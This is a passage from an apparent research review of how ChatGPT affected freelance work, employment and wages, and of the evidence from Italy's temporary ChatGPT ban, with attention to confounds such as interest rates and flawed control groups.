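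Clients' greater reliance on past work seems to contradict Siddiq and Zhang's finding that reputation matters less. The two may be compatible, because Siddiq and Zhang's measure would also fall if clients ordered fewer translations. If clients do rely more on past work, beginners with no history on the platform have lost one of the few ways to show ability.

### Who moved into programming?

Freelancers can also respond by changing what they offer. Liu and colleagues studied moves into programming, where the average job on their platform paid $345, compared with $239 for other work. Programming posts fell about as much as posts for other exposed work, but bids fell much less, so bids per job rose about 12% more. New freelancer registrations did not show a matching rise, which suggests that freelancers already on the platform had moved into programming.

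Liu and colleagues then followed 132,260 freelancers who bid both before and after the launch. These freelancers were 6.7% of bidders but made 60% of the bids. The researchers compared those who had worked entirely in exposed fields with those who had worked entirely in other fields, and measured how much of the work each group bid on was programming.

Established freelancers shifted most toward programming. The programming share rose by 7 percentage points, from about 36%, among those with a perfect five-star rating, and by 1.4 points, from about 28%, among everyone else. It rose by 10.8 points among freelancers who had earned money before the launch and fell by 0.7 points among those who had not.

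Liu and colleagues call the first group in each comparison high-skilled, but 75% of freelancers had no reviews, and many had never earned anything on the platform. Each comparison is therefore mostly between freelancers who had already won work and those who had not. A freelancer with no past clients may have wanted to move into programming just as much but had nothing to support a bid.

Among freelancers with earnings before the launch, those who stayed in exposed fields lost about 19% of their monthly earnings relative to freelancers in other fields. Those who moved into programming earned about 12% more per bid, and their total earnings did not change significantly. The people who moved were more successful to begin with, so the difference can't all be due to moving. Moving also doesn't necessarily mean learning to program. *From Producing to Validating* (2026) reports that freelancers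 use AI to explore unfamiliar skills but don't trust it as their main teacher, because its answers are inconsistent and take time to check.

### Bidding less and aiming higher

*Worker Repositioning and Technological Change*, by Yiu, Seamans and colleagues, uses Upwork's own records to track how freelancers changed their work. In the version published in *Organization Science*, freelancers more exposed to AI moved away from their earlier fields and bid on higher-value contracts. Highly skilled freelancers were less likely to reduce their activity, change field or move to larger contracts.

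In an earlier version of the paper, freelancers who had been active for at least three months before ChatGPT's launch submitted 51 to 62% fewer bids afterwards, according to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine. Total contracts and earnings on the platform held steady, though, and newcomers, many of them outside the United States, made up part of the difference.

The same earlier version, *Strategic Responses to Technological Change* (2024), reports the opposite result on contract size. Freelancers changed field or left where demand had fallen, and aimed at lower-value jobs where more competitors had arrived. The magazine describes a shift away from contracts worth over $1,000 that was strongest among skilled freelancers. The published paper compares people by their exposure to AI instead, so both patterns could exist in different parts of the market. But because the direction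 of the result depends on the comparison, it is weak evidence that freelancers in general moved to bigger or smaller jobs.

The two teams also disagree about who changes field. Liu and colleagues found that established freelancers moved more than others, whereas Yiu and colleagues found that skilled freelancers moved less. Their different definitions probably explain much of the disagreement. Yiu and colleagues measured skill by the level that clients had requested in a freelancer's completed jobs, so even their least skilled freelancers had won work. The freelancers most likely to move may be those with a good record but no deep specialism. A general copywriter with fifty satisfied clients, for example, has less to lose by changing field than a specialist in patent translation. In slides from October 2024, Yiu and colleagues add that skilled and experienced freelancers were more likely to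 mention AI in their profiles while staying in their field.

Platform records don't show how price negotiations changed. Hasan interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers, most of them students, in the summer of 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, and 16 said it was replacing freelance work. Eleven of those 16 thought it was replacing other people, such as beginners or people in other trades. One woman said that when she asked clients why they offered less, they answered, "I can do this with AI, too," a belief that can lower offers even if it is wrong.

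Another freelancer said that his community had once refused to design a logo for less than five dollars, and that people now charged one to three. He first blamed inexperienced freelancers who undercut the rest, then design templates and AI. The interviews can't measure how common such price cuts are, and Teutloff and colleagues found no significant fall in clients' stated budgets up to September 2023.

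Hasan warns that if AI takes the basic tasks, beginners lose the work that used to make them experts. Another interviewee described clients who build 60 to 70% of a program with AI, get stuck and then need a fairly senior developer to finish it. That would leave fewer small jobs for newcomers to learn on, but Teutloff and colleagues, who have the best available counts, found that job posts for novices were still growing in the first nine months after the launch.

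## Did employees lose jobs or pay?

The losses among freelance writers and translators need not recur among employees, whose jobs combine many tasks under contracts that are slower to end.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (2025), Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues studied AI applications that American firms built between 2010 and 2023, mostly before generative AI, and estimated which tasks each application could take over. In their model, demand for an occupation depends on how much of its work AI can do and whether that work is concentrated in a few tasks. A chatbot that handles most of what a customer service agent does reduces the need for agents. Software that only files expense reports frees part of an employee's week for other work, which can make the employee more valuable.

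Their estimates fit this model. An occupation whose tasks were on average one standard deviation more exposed to AI lost about 14.5% of its share of a firm's employment over five years. If the exposure was one standard deviation more concentrated in a few tasks, the share rose by about 7.5%. Firms that adopted AI also grew faster and hired more people, so the net effect on exposed occupations was small. Any effect of ChatGPT on employees should therefore be smaller and slower than the effect on freelancers. It should appear first in hiring, which a company can cut without dismissing anyone.

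### Young workers in American payroll records

The most widely discussed evidence of such an effect comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), which used records from ADP, the largest payroll company in the United States. The paper's sample covered 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month, including 250,000 to 350,000 aged 22 to 25, at firms that had used ADP continuously since January 2021. The government's monthly household survey reaches about 50,000 employed people of all ages, too few to follow young workers in particular occupations.

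The researchers ranked occupations by exposure score and divided them into fifths. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which summarises the August 2026 revision, reports that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths between November 2022 and June 2026, and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). The gap was 15% in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and there was no sign of job losses across the whole economy.

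About half of the gap is growth that the exposed occupations missed, as it was for freelance writing. Young health aides, for example, had gained jobs faster than older ones. Attributing the whole gap to AI assumes parallel trends, meaning that young software developers would have done as well without AI. The researchers acknowledge that some of the divergence began before generative AI was widely used.

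A firm that employs many young programmers may have had a bad year for reasons unrelated to AI. To control for such shocks, Brynjolfsson and colleagues included a separate constant for each firm in each month, so that the regression compares more and less exposed young workers at the same employer. In the November 2025 version, employment in the most exposed fifth fell by 15 log points relative to the least exposed fifth, or about 14% (the abstract gives 16%). In the August 2026 revision, which used improved data processing, the estimates had the same sign but depended more on the choice of specification.

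The gap shrinks when the researchers account for education. It is also larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, mainly because of differences in education, health care and public administration, so 19% is probably too high an estimate for the whole country. The researchers call the gap a descriptive pattern, not a causal estimate.

Most of the adjustment came from hiring fewer young people, not from more of them leaving. Base pay changed little, though that measure leaves out bonuses and company shares.

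### Uses that automate and uses that assist

An exposure score doesn't distinguish work that AI takes over from work it helps with. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore added data from Anthropic on several million conversations with its chatbot, Claude. Anthropic had a language model match the conversations to occupational tasks and sort them into automating and augmenting. A conversation counts as automating if the user hands over a task or feeds results back until the task is done. It counts as augmenting, or assisting a person who stays in charge, if the user refines a draft, learns something or has work checked.

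Employment fell for young workers in occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks. In occupations where people mostly use it to augment their own work, employment was flat or rising, particularly for experienced workers. This is better evidence of substitution than exposure alone, because interest rates or a slump in technology hiring would not obviously divide occupations in the same way. However, the data show how Claude's users work, not how employers do. A person can hand over a task completely and still keep the job, or gain work if cheaper output attracts more customers.

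Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge that can be written down and taught more easily than knowledge gained on the job, and recent graduates have mainly the first kind. In their latest data, employment fell for young workers in occupations that rely on written knowledge and rose for experienced workers in occupations that rely on practice. On Upwork, by contrast, a good record did not protect writers, possibly because a freelance client buys only the finished text, whereas an employer also needs someone who knows its customers, systems and past mistakes.

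### Junior hiring at firms that adopt AI

Exposure scores also don't show whether a company uses AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) counts a firm as an adopter if it has advertised at least one job for someone to build generative AI into its operations. By March 2025, 10,433 of about 281,000 American firms (3.7%) had done so, but they had about 16% of the positions in the data, which come from online résumés.

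Junior employment at firms that adopted AI and at other firms moved in parallel from 2015 to 2022. It began to fall at adopters in the first quarter of 2023 and was about 9% lower, relative to other firms, after six quarters. Senior employment showed no break in trend. A stricter comparison, between junior and senior staff in the same firm and quarter, also found a relative decline of about 9% for juniors. Within adopters, junior employment fell most in occupations exposed to AI, and tasks that AI can do became less common in junior job ads.

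Firms that adopted AI hired fewer juniors. Fewer juniors left these firms too, but hiring fell much more than departures did, and promotions rose only slightly. Hosseini and Lichtinger also tested whether junior employment at these firms was unusually sensitive to monetary policy and found no sign of it.

However, the fall in hiring began within months of the launch, when few companies could have rebuilt their work around a chatbot. Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that firms expected AI to do junior work soon and held back hiring because it is expensive to hire people and later dismiss them. They can't test this directly. If they are right, some of the lost hiring could return where AI falls short of those expectations.

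These firms had only 16% of positions, so if their share of junior staff was typical and AI caused the whole 9%, it removed about 1.4% of junior jobs overall (0.16 × 0.09). That is far too little to explain the gap in the ADP records. The comparison is rough, though, because the two studies define young or junior workers differently and many firms use AI without advertising for specialists.

### Denmark: a precise zero

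In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed workers in late 2024 about whether they used chatbots and linked the answers to official Danish records of monthly earnings and hours up to December 2024. The survey reached 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in eleven exposed occupations, including software developers, journalists, accountants and teachers.

Chatbot users earned more than comparable non-users, by about 9% where the employer encouraged use and 4% where it did not, but the whole difference existed before ChatGPT launched in November 2022. After the launch, users' earnings and hours changed no differently from those of non-users, and the confidence intervals exclude average effects larger than 2%. The limit was 1% in an earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025). There was also no effect among people who used chatbots daily or said they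 saved more than an hour a day. Among users, 97.7% said chatbots had not changed their earnings.

Small time savings explain part of this. The earlier version estimated them at 3% of working time on average, and in the later version 85% of users said they spent the saved time on other tasks. About 8% of all users had also taken on new tasks, such as checking AI output, compared with about 17% where employers promoted chatbots. An employer can't cut an employee's hours by the 20 minutes a chatbot saves as easily as a client can cancel an order.

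Users did move into new occupations more often than non-users. By December 2024, the difference was about 4% of a full-time job. Those who switched tended to enter better-paid occupations where chatbots are more useful. Chatbots may help newcomers learn the work, but people may also start using chatbots because they have just changed jobs.

Danish employers can hire and dismiss people about as easily as American ones, so rigid employment law probably doesn't explain the lack of an effect. Early-career workers' share of jobs also fell in several exposed Danish occupations, by about 0.6 percentage points from about 8%. But it fell no more at the 43% of workplaces that encouraged chatbot use. The estimates are consistent with an extra decline of at most a third of a point at those workplaces, so chatbot adoption could explain at most 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33), or under a quarter of the total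 fall.

Comparing adopters with non-adopters would miss any cut in junior hiring that all employers made equally because they expected AI to improve. The difference in actual use between the two groups is also less clear, since about 40% of workers had tried chatbots on the job even where their employer did not promote them.

### Lower pay and fewer moves between jobs

A company that needs exposed workers less can also pay new ones less. In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) looked for this in American industries such as information, finance and professional services. They used official wage statistics to compare occupations with different exposure scores within the same industry and year, and résumés and job advertisements to compare them within the same firm and year. They also accounted for how easily people could do each job from home.

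The results below compare an occupation near the top of the exposure range (the 90th percentile) with one near the bottom (the 10th).

| Outcome | Change relative to less exposed work | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Median hourly wage, 2025 | −4.9% | Official statistics |
| Wages in job advertisements, 2026 | −8.7% | Job advertisements |
| Starting wages, 2026 | −10.8% | Partly modelled from several sources |
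| Total employment | No detectable change | Official statistics |
| Workers leaving their employer each year | −3.0 percentage points, about a fifth | Résumés |
| Moves straight to another job | −2.8 percentage points, over a quarter | Résumés |

Workers in exposed occupations were no more likely to end up without a job. They stayed in their jobs, apparently because other employers offered them less. Azar and colleagues also estimated that, in the most exposed fifth, a 1% higher wage was associated with about 5.2% fewer departures before the launch but only 2.9% fewer afterwards. When workers have no better options elsewhere, their employer can hold down wages without losing them.

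By 2026, starting wages had fallen by about 7.5% in junior positions and 3.2% in mid-level ones, while the estimate for senior positions was not statistically significant. In junior positions, starting wages fell at least as much for older people as for young ones, so being young did not cause the decline.

The size of the wage effect in the official statistics is uncertain because it depends on how the researchers weight occupations to make exposed and unexposed ones comparable. The estimated fall averages about 4.6% over 2023 to 2025 with their preferred weights and 1.3% without them. All of their checks show a fall, so the direction is more credible than the size.

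Official survey data also point to weaker hiring. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (2026), Ahn and Carollo, two economists at the Federal Reserve Board, used the government's household survey to compare groups by their exposure to AI and by how often employers in their field ask for AI skills. Since language models arrived, the chance of finding work has fallen more for unemployed people from exposed, AI-adopting fields than for other groups. The chance of losing a job has changed about as much for workers in those fields as for everyone else.

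Ahn and Carollo estimate, with considerable uncertainty, that this has raised the natural rate of unemployment by about 0.2 percentage points, or one person in 500 in the labour force. The natural rate is the unemployment rate when the economy is neither booming nor in a slump. Highly exposed workers still have lower unemployment than others, and their chances of finding or changing jobs have recently shown signs of recovery.

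### The decline before the launch

All the American estimates above depend on the two groups having followed similar trends before ChatGPT. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* that they had not, and call the launch a faulty natural experiment for jobs.

They first used unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. For each state and each of 22 broad occupational groups, they divided the number of people claiming benefits by the number employed, which approximates a worker's risk of unemployment. Construction is the group least exposed to AI, and computing is the most exposed. Unemployment risk is normally 20 to 80% lower in exposed groups. This gap began to shrink sharply in early 2022 and disappeared in some quarters between 2023 and 2025.

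In the most exposed groups, risk started rising months before ChatGPT's launch and levelled off afterwards. If chatbots were the cause, risk should have kept rising as more firms used them. GitHub Copilot, the coding assistant released in June 2022, can't explain the early rise either, because office staff, engineers and lawyers saw the same rise. After accounting for interest rates, the researchers find no significant extra effect of exposure after the launch.

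Benefit records don't cover graduates who have never had a job, so Frank and colleagues studied 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. They measured how well each graduating class was represented among people starting jobs in the most exposed tenth. If the class of 2022 made up 10% of everyone starting a job in a given month but 9% of those starting one of the most exposed jobs, it was 10% under-represented.

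The classes of 2013 to 2020 followed nearly identical paths in their first two years after graduating. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were less successful at getting jobs exposed to AI, but they were already behind before ChatGPT launched in November 2022, and there was no sharp change at the launch. In the least exposed tenth of jobs, these classes did not differ from earlier ones. But the 2022 class was also under-represented in well-paid jobs, whether or not AI could do the work, which suggests that the job market was weak for graduates in general.

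The researchers also used university syllabuses to measure how far each graduate's courses had covered tasks that AI can do. After the launch, graduates with more of this training found jobs slightly faster, which is hard to explain if AI had made their skills worthless. But students did not choose their degrees at random, and another of the study's results fits an effect of AI, because the extra pay for a more exposed first job shrank by about 70% after the launch. Azar and colleagues' finding of lower starting wages does not independently confirm this, because both studies use salary estimates from the same company, Revelio Labs.

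Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), economists at Google, which sells AI, also date the turning point to months before the launch, as Axios' *The Fed may have crushed entry-level jobs more than AI* (2026) reported. According to the Economic Innovation Group's *Looking for the Ladder*, which published the two economists' paper, almost half of the employment decline among software engineers and customer service workers, the ADP study's main examples, had happened by June 2023. That was six months after the launch, and few firms could have replaced staff with a chatbot so quickly.

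### The reply

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen accept much of this in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026). They report that with a separate constant for each firm and month, the fall in employment among exposed young workers becomes significant only in 2024. Factors other than AI probably caused at least part of the earlier decline.

They defend the rest on three grounds. First, the gap has kept widening up to mid-2026, well after interest rates peaked. Second, the fall before the launch only reversed a temporary boom, returning exposed young workers by November 2022 to roughly their pre-pandemic position relative to other young workers, while the later fall took them below it. Third, they would not expect an ordinary slump to hit young workers in occupations where AI automates work and spare their older colleagues.

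These points answer much of Frank and colleagues' case, because that case is strongest for 2022 and 2023. Their job records for graduates stop in December 2024 and their unemployment records in October 2025. Unemployment claims also don't count people who were never hired. But an effect that starts in 2024 comes more than a year after ChatGPT's launch. Researchers who accept that date lose the main advantage of the natural experiment, a sharp and unexpected change, and have to rely on the pattern across ages and types of work.

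### How can all the results hold?

The main findings look contradictory when set side by side.

| Study | Country, data until | Comparison | Jobs | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US, June 2026 | Young workers in more and less exposed occupations | −19% | Little difference in base pay |
| Hosseini and Lichtinger | US, early 2025 | AI adopters and other firms | Junior jobs −9% | Not reported here |
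| Humlum and Vestergaard | Denmark, December 2024 | Chatbot users and non-users, encouraging and other workplaces | Effects above 2% excluded | Effects above 2% excluded |
| Azar and colleagues | US, 2025 and June 2026 | More and less exposed occupations | No detectable change in total | −4.9% for all workers, −10.8% for new ones |
| Ahn and Carollo | US, mid-2026 | Groups by exposure and adoption | Harder to find work, no extra job loss | Wage advantage grew more slowly |
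| Frank and colleagues | US, October 2025 | More and less exposed occupations | Risk rose from early 2022, no break at launch | Smaller premium for exposed first jobs |

Employment can fall sharply among young workers while barely changing overall. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers, of whom 80 are aged 22 to 25. Each year employers hire 20 people aged 22, and 20 others turn 26. Then employers cut hiring to 16 a year. After four years the number of young workers has fallen from 80 to 64, or 20%, while the occupation has lost 16 people, or 1.6%. Nobody has lost a job, and unemployment claims have not changed. Azar and colleagues could easily miss a 1.6% fall in total employment.

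Hiring also explains part of the disagreement about pay. Employers rarely cut the wages of current employees, so a weaker market affects advertised and starting wages first. The Danish comparison follows mostly people who were already working, and the ADP records show little change in base pay. But the fall in pay in the official American statistics covers everyone in an occupation, not only new employees, so it conflicts with the ADP records unless the difference comes from the industries each study covers.

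Age and hiring don't explain why the Danish results differ from Hosseini and Lichtinger's American ones. Danish workplaces that encouraged chatbots cut young staff by at most about 4% relative to others (a third of a percentage point out of an early-career share of 8%), while the American adopters cut junior staff by 9%. The results may differ because the studies define adoption differently. In Denmark, 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbots, but only 3.7% of the American firms had advertised for a specialist to build AI into their work. Firms that do so probably also change more about whom they hire. National conditions may matter too, though SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute, cites research that also found less hiring of young workers exposed to AI in the United Kingdom.

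The Danish records also end in December 2024. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' strictest comparison implies that the effect in American firms began during that year. If so, Humlum and Vestergaard's data would cover at most its first twelve months. The same comparison with Danish records from 2025 and 2026 would show whether the estimated effect in Denmark stayed at zero.

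## Was it ChatGPT, or other events of the same months?

When ChatGPT launched in November 2022, the US Federal Reserve had been raising interest rates since March, technology companies were cutting staff, and the pandemic's boom in online work was ending. Each of these could have reduced the kinds of work that ChatGPT can do, which studies call "exposed" work. A control group removes the effect of an outside event only if the event affects both groups equally, so these events could explain a fall in exposed work relative to the control group only if they hit exposed work harder.

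### Interest rates, layoffs and the end of the pandemic boom

Higher interest rates make firms postpone spending that pays off slowly, such as new software and junior staff. Computing has the highest AI exposure scores of any large occupational group, so a rise in rates can make the effect of AI look larger than it is.

Frank and colleagues showed how large this mistake could be, using American unemployment claims from 2015 to 2025. In their first model, which did not allow interest rates to affect exposed and unexposed occupations differently, the launch appeared to raise unemployment risk in a fully exposed occupation by 82% relative to one with no exposure. When they allowed for this difference, the estimate became a statistically insignificant fall of 22%.

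The corrected model isn't reliable either. The 22% applies at an interest rate of zero, and rates have been around 4% or higher since the launch. At a rate of 5%, the model implies that ChatGPT nearly halved exposed workers' relative risk of unemployment, which is hard to believe. The likely reason is that the rate exceeded 3% in only two months before the launch, so the model has to extrapolate from years of low rates. Frank and colleagues acknowledge that the launch and the rate rises are nearly indistinguishable in their records. For the same reason, those records can't rule out an effect of ChatGPT.

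Programmers faced other pressures too. Technology firms had hired heavily during the pandemic, and job postings for software developers peaked in early 2022 and then fell sharply. From the 2022 tax year, American firms had to spread the deduction for research costs, which include developers' pay, over five years instead of taking it at once. Frank's team offers the tax change only as a hypothesis, because they know of no peer-reviewed estimate of its effect on jobs.

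The end of the boom in remote work causes a similar bias, because many jobs that people can do from home also have high exposure scores. Unemployment risk in these jobs fell further below the risk in other jobs during 2020 and 2021, so some of the later deterioration may be a return to normal.

The best evidence against other causes comes from comparing workers within an industry or trade. The gap Brynjolfsson and colleagues found among young workers remains after excluding technology firms and controlling for interest rates and remote work, as Frank and colleagues themselves report. Nearly all work on freelance platforms is remote, so a return to offices should reduce orders for video editing as well as for writing. Interest rates also can't easily explain why translation between Western European languages lost more work than translation involving Arabic or Hebrew, or why Stack Overflow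 lost more questions about Python than about company cloud systems. Those differences match what GPT-3.5 could do. Other causes are therefore a much bigger problem for the studies of salaried jobs than for those of freelance writing or Stack Overflow.

### Other AI tools

Some people used AI tools such as GitHub Copilot before ChatGPT launched, so part of AI's effect falls in the "before" period and a before-and-after comparison understates it. Researchers may also attribute the effects of rival tools released later to ChatGPT, which would overstate ChatGPT's effect.

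*Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024), a study of scientists' use of ChatGPT, defines a "clean period" from the launch to 5 February 2023, the day before Google introduced its chatbot Bard. ChatGPT was the only major public chatbot in those 68 days. But posting on Stack Overflow began to decline steadily about eight weeks after the launch, so the clean period covers less than two weeks of the decline. Almost every estimate of a lasting effect therefore includes some use of rival tools.

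Competing language models matter little for the months that most launch studies cover. Even in the year to June 2024, ChatGPT accounted for about 90% of Google searches for language models. A writer who lost a client to Bard also lost the client to AI. Studies that run into 2024 have a bigger problem, because Google changed its search engine that year, which changed how many people reached the websites that researchers were tracking.

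### Control groups that also used ChatGPT

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues' estimate for Stack Overflow is too small if programmers on their Russian and Chinese comparison sites were using ChatGPT despite OpenAI's restrictions.

Bao and colleagues tested whether restrictions on access keep people from using ChatGPT. They had ChatGPT polish scientific abstracts written before its release, then trained a classifier to tell the originals from the polished versions, which overuse words such as "delve". They ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. By August 2023 ChatGPT had apparently helped to write about 12.6% of them. Use was 7.7% higher in countries without official access than in countries with it. Most preprints from the countries without access came from China, and the gap opened before the Chinese public could freely use Ernie Bot, the first major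 legal alternative there.

Programmers asking questions in Chinese may have used ChatGPT less than scientists who have to publish in English, because those scientists have an unusually strong reason to get round a restriction. Still, if ChatGPT had reduced posting on all the comparison sites by 5%, the true average fall on Stack Overflow would be about 19% instead of the published 15%. Del Rio-Chanona's team got a similar result without the Russian and Chinese sites, which suggests that ChatGPT had little effect on posting there, although the remaining comparison sites cover mathematics, which some people were also asking ChatGPT about.

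### Work that moves into the control group

Suppose a treated market and a control market each have 1,000 job posts a month. After the launch, posts in the treated market fall to 800. Of the 200 lost posts, 50 move to the control market, which would otherwise have stayed at 1,000 and now has 1,050. Difference-in-differences gives

$$(800 - 1000) - (1050 - 1000) = -250$$

The treated market actually lost 200 posts, so the comparison overstates the loss of writing work by a quarter. In proportions, it shows a fall of 23.8% instead of 20%. Freelance work as a whole fell by only 150 posts, because the other 50 still exist under a different label.

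This could have happened in Teutloff and colleagues' study, where posts in the control group rose by 17% after the launch. The writing and translation clusters lost roughly 530 of their 4,800 or so weekly posts. If all of those had moved to the control group, they would explain the whole rise only if the 45 control clusters averaged fewer than 70 posts a week. The median cluster in the study's programming-heavy "complementary" group had 185. If the control clusters were about that size, posts that moved could explain less than two-fifths of the rise. The true share is probably far lower, since few clients who stop ordering blog posts need the kinds of work in the control clusters instead.

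Clients may also use the money they save on writing to buy something else, such as a promotional video. The control group then gains from AI even though no job post has moved into it, so the comparison again exaggerates the writers' loss.

Workers who change occupations create the opposite bias in studies of pay. If displaced writers start bidding for data-entry jobs, the extra competition lowers earnings in the control group, and the writers' losses look smaller than they are. Liu and colleagues measured movement into programming, which was in their treated group, so it probably had little effect on their comparison.

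### People missing from the data

Data that contain only surviving accounts usually understate losses. Suppose 100 writers each earn $1,000 a month. After the launch, 20 of them lose all their work and close their accounts, while the other 80 earn $950. Total earnings have fallen by 24%, but profiles collected afterwards show a fall of only 5%.

Siddiq and Zhang's Upwork profiles are more likely to miss freelancers who left the platform than Hui and colleagues' are, because they date from more than three years after the launch rather than less than five months. Counts of clients' job posts don't have this problem, which is one reason to trust Demirci and colleagues' estimate for writing more than estimates based on individual freelancers' earnings. Payroll studies have a milder version of it, because a sample of firms that stayed with the same payroll company leaves out those that closed.

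People missing from the data can also create an apparent effect where there is none. Frank and colleagues measured how long graduates took to find their first job. In the classes of 2017 to 2022, those who entered occupations highly exposed to AI found work up to a month sooner than their classmates. In the classes of 2023 and 2024, they seemed to take about half a month longer, as one would expect if AI were making those jobs harder to get. But the records ended in December 2024, so they include 2024 graduates only if they found work within months. When the researchers counted only first jobs that began within 12 months of graduation, the reversal disappeared, and 2023 graduates who entered highly exposed occupations again found work sooner than their classmates.

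### Availability and use

Launch studies estimate the average effect of ChatGPT on everyone with access, including people who didn't use it. Dividing that average by the share who used it gives the effect on users. If posts fall by 6% among people with access and 20% of them use ChatGPT, users have cut their posting by 30%.

The division is valid only under certain assumptions, besides parallel trends:

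- ChatGPT affects only the people who use it themselves.
- Nobody in the control group uses it. If some do, the correct divisor is the difference between the two groups' adoption rates.
- The adoption rate describes the same people and months as the outcome, and users would otherwise have posted about as much as everyone else.

The first assumption fails in markets. A copywriter who has never used ChatGPT can still lose clients who use it, so dividing writers' losses by the share of writers who use it would be meaningless. Similarly, people who answer questions on Stack Overflow may stop because fewer people visit, even if they don't use ChatGPT themselves.

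The method works better for people who ask questions, and it changes how to interpret the Reddit result. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* rules out a fall of more than 3.4% in posts to advice communities during the first six months. It also cites an estimate that nearly 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 were using generative AI within two years, so the share in those first months was presumably much lower. If it was 10%, the result rules out only falls of more than 34% among users. Early users may therefore have asked strangers far fewer questions without a detectable change in total posts.

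### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT offers a second experiment, because other countries kept access. On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against it over privacy, and OpenAI cut off Italian users until 28 April. Researchers compared programmers in Italy with those in France, Austria, Spain and Portugal. All five countries use the euro, so they share a central bank interest rate, and a month is too short for tax law or working habits to change much. The comparison therefore avoids most of the other explanations that complicate the launch studies.

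*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) covered more than 8,000 GitHub users in its study of Italy's ChatGPT ban. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release on a given day fell from 2.4% to 1.2% over the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Other measures of these users' output did not change significantly, and neither did any measure for users without an affiliation. Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the fall to the time people spent getting round the ban.

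A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced that paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), and the main result changed. Overall output no longer changed significantly, though users closed fewer issues (bug reports and requests). People who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later produced more without ChatGPT, and projects accepted more of their proposed changes. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the evidence for higher output is weak, but the evidence for more accepted changes remains strong. The researchers suggest that beginners lost time to ChatGPT's faulty code, and cite a test in which people overlooked 39% of the errors in its programming answers.

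Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, studied the same ban over 16 weeks and found nearly the opposite. Productivity, which they measured by new projects, code changes and proposed changes, fell 6.4% during the ban. The whole loss came from the least experienced quarter of users, whose productivity fell 15.2%.

| Study | GitHub users | Control countries | Period compared | All users | Less experienced users |
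|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Over 8,000 | Austria, France | 2 working days before and after | Releases −50%, only among users with an affiliation | No significant change in releases for newer accounts |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Over 36,000 | Austria, France, Spain | 4 working days before and after | No significant change in output | Chance of any output on a day up about 8% |
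| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 | France, Portugal | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after | −6.4% | −15.2% |

The length of the window doesn't explain the conflict, because in Bonabi and colleagues' weekly estimates, productivity was already 7.9% lower in the first week of the ban, the week that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. The teams also defined beginners differently, one as the newer half of accounts and the other as the newest quarter, but that would not obviously reverse the result.

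The only other week with a notable fall was the fourth, which contained 25 April, a public holiday in Italy but not in France. The model adjusts for the number of working days, but not for people who also took the Monday off. Reviews, issues and discussions rose 9.6% above their level before the ban once access returned. Italians had the same access in both periods, so access alone can't explain the difference. Together, the ban studies suggest that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' output slightly or not at all, and they don't settle whether beginners gained or lost.

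### How people got round the blocks

Many Italians probably never lost access to ChatGPT. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Google searches about VPNs, programs that can make a computer appear to be in another country, were 52 points higher than expected on the first working day of the ban, on an index from 0 to 100. They were about 21 points higher on average that week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals where its users are, rose by about 9%.

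Circumvention makes the measured effect of the ban too small. Bonabi and colleagues checked for this by looking at the first week alone, assuming few people had a VPN by then, and got similar results. But the search data show that people were looking for VPNs from the first working day, so that week was not free of circumvention.

The teams also disagree about substitutes. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Bard and Claude remained accessible, whereas Bonabi and colleagues write that they reached Europe in July 2023 and May 2024 respectively. The specific dates are more convincing. GitHub Copilot did stay available, and Bonabi's team tested whether programmers had switched to it by comparing projects according to how well Copilot supported their programming languages. Productivity fell by 5.2% where Copilot offered full support and 8.5% where it did not. The smaller fall with full support would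 fit a few programmers having switched, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that the two falls differ.

### GitHub activity across 147 countries

Quispe and Grijalba (2024), in *Impact of the Availability of Chat-GPT on Software Development Activity*, compared 120 countries where OpenAI offered ChatGPT with 27 where it did not. They counted GitHub pushes (uploads of code) per 100,000 people in each quarter from 2020 onwards.

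With ordinary difference-in-differences, ChatGPT's estimated effect was 899 additional pushes per 100,000 people, which would more than double the average of 742. A synthetic control gave 595, which was not statistically significant. Synthetic difference-in-differences, which gives more weight to the control countries and earlier quarters that best match the treated group, gave 646 and was significant. The estimated increases in the numbers of projects and developers were significant only with the ordinary method.

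These effects are too large to take literally, partly because Quispe and Grijalba compared absolute numbers rather than percentages across countries with very different amounts of programming. Suppose a rich country has 2,000 pushes per 100,000 people and a poor one has 100, and both grow by 30%. The rich country gains 600 and the poor one 30, so the comparison gives an effect of 570 although both grew at the same rate. The weighted method reduces this problem but may not remove it. The article also describes 13 quarters of data, but the number of observations in its results implies 16, so it is unclear how long after the launch the data run.

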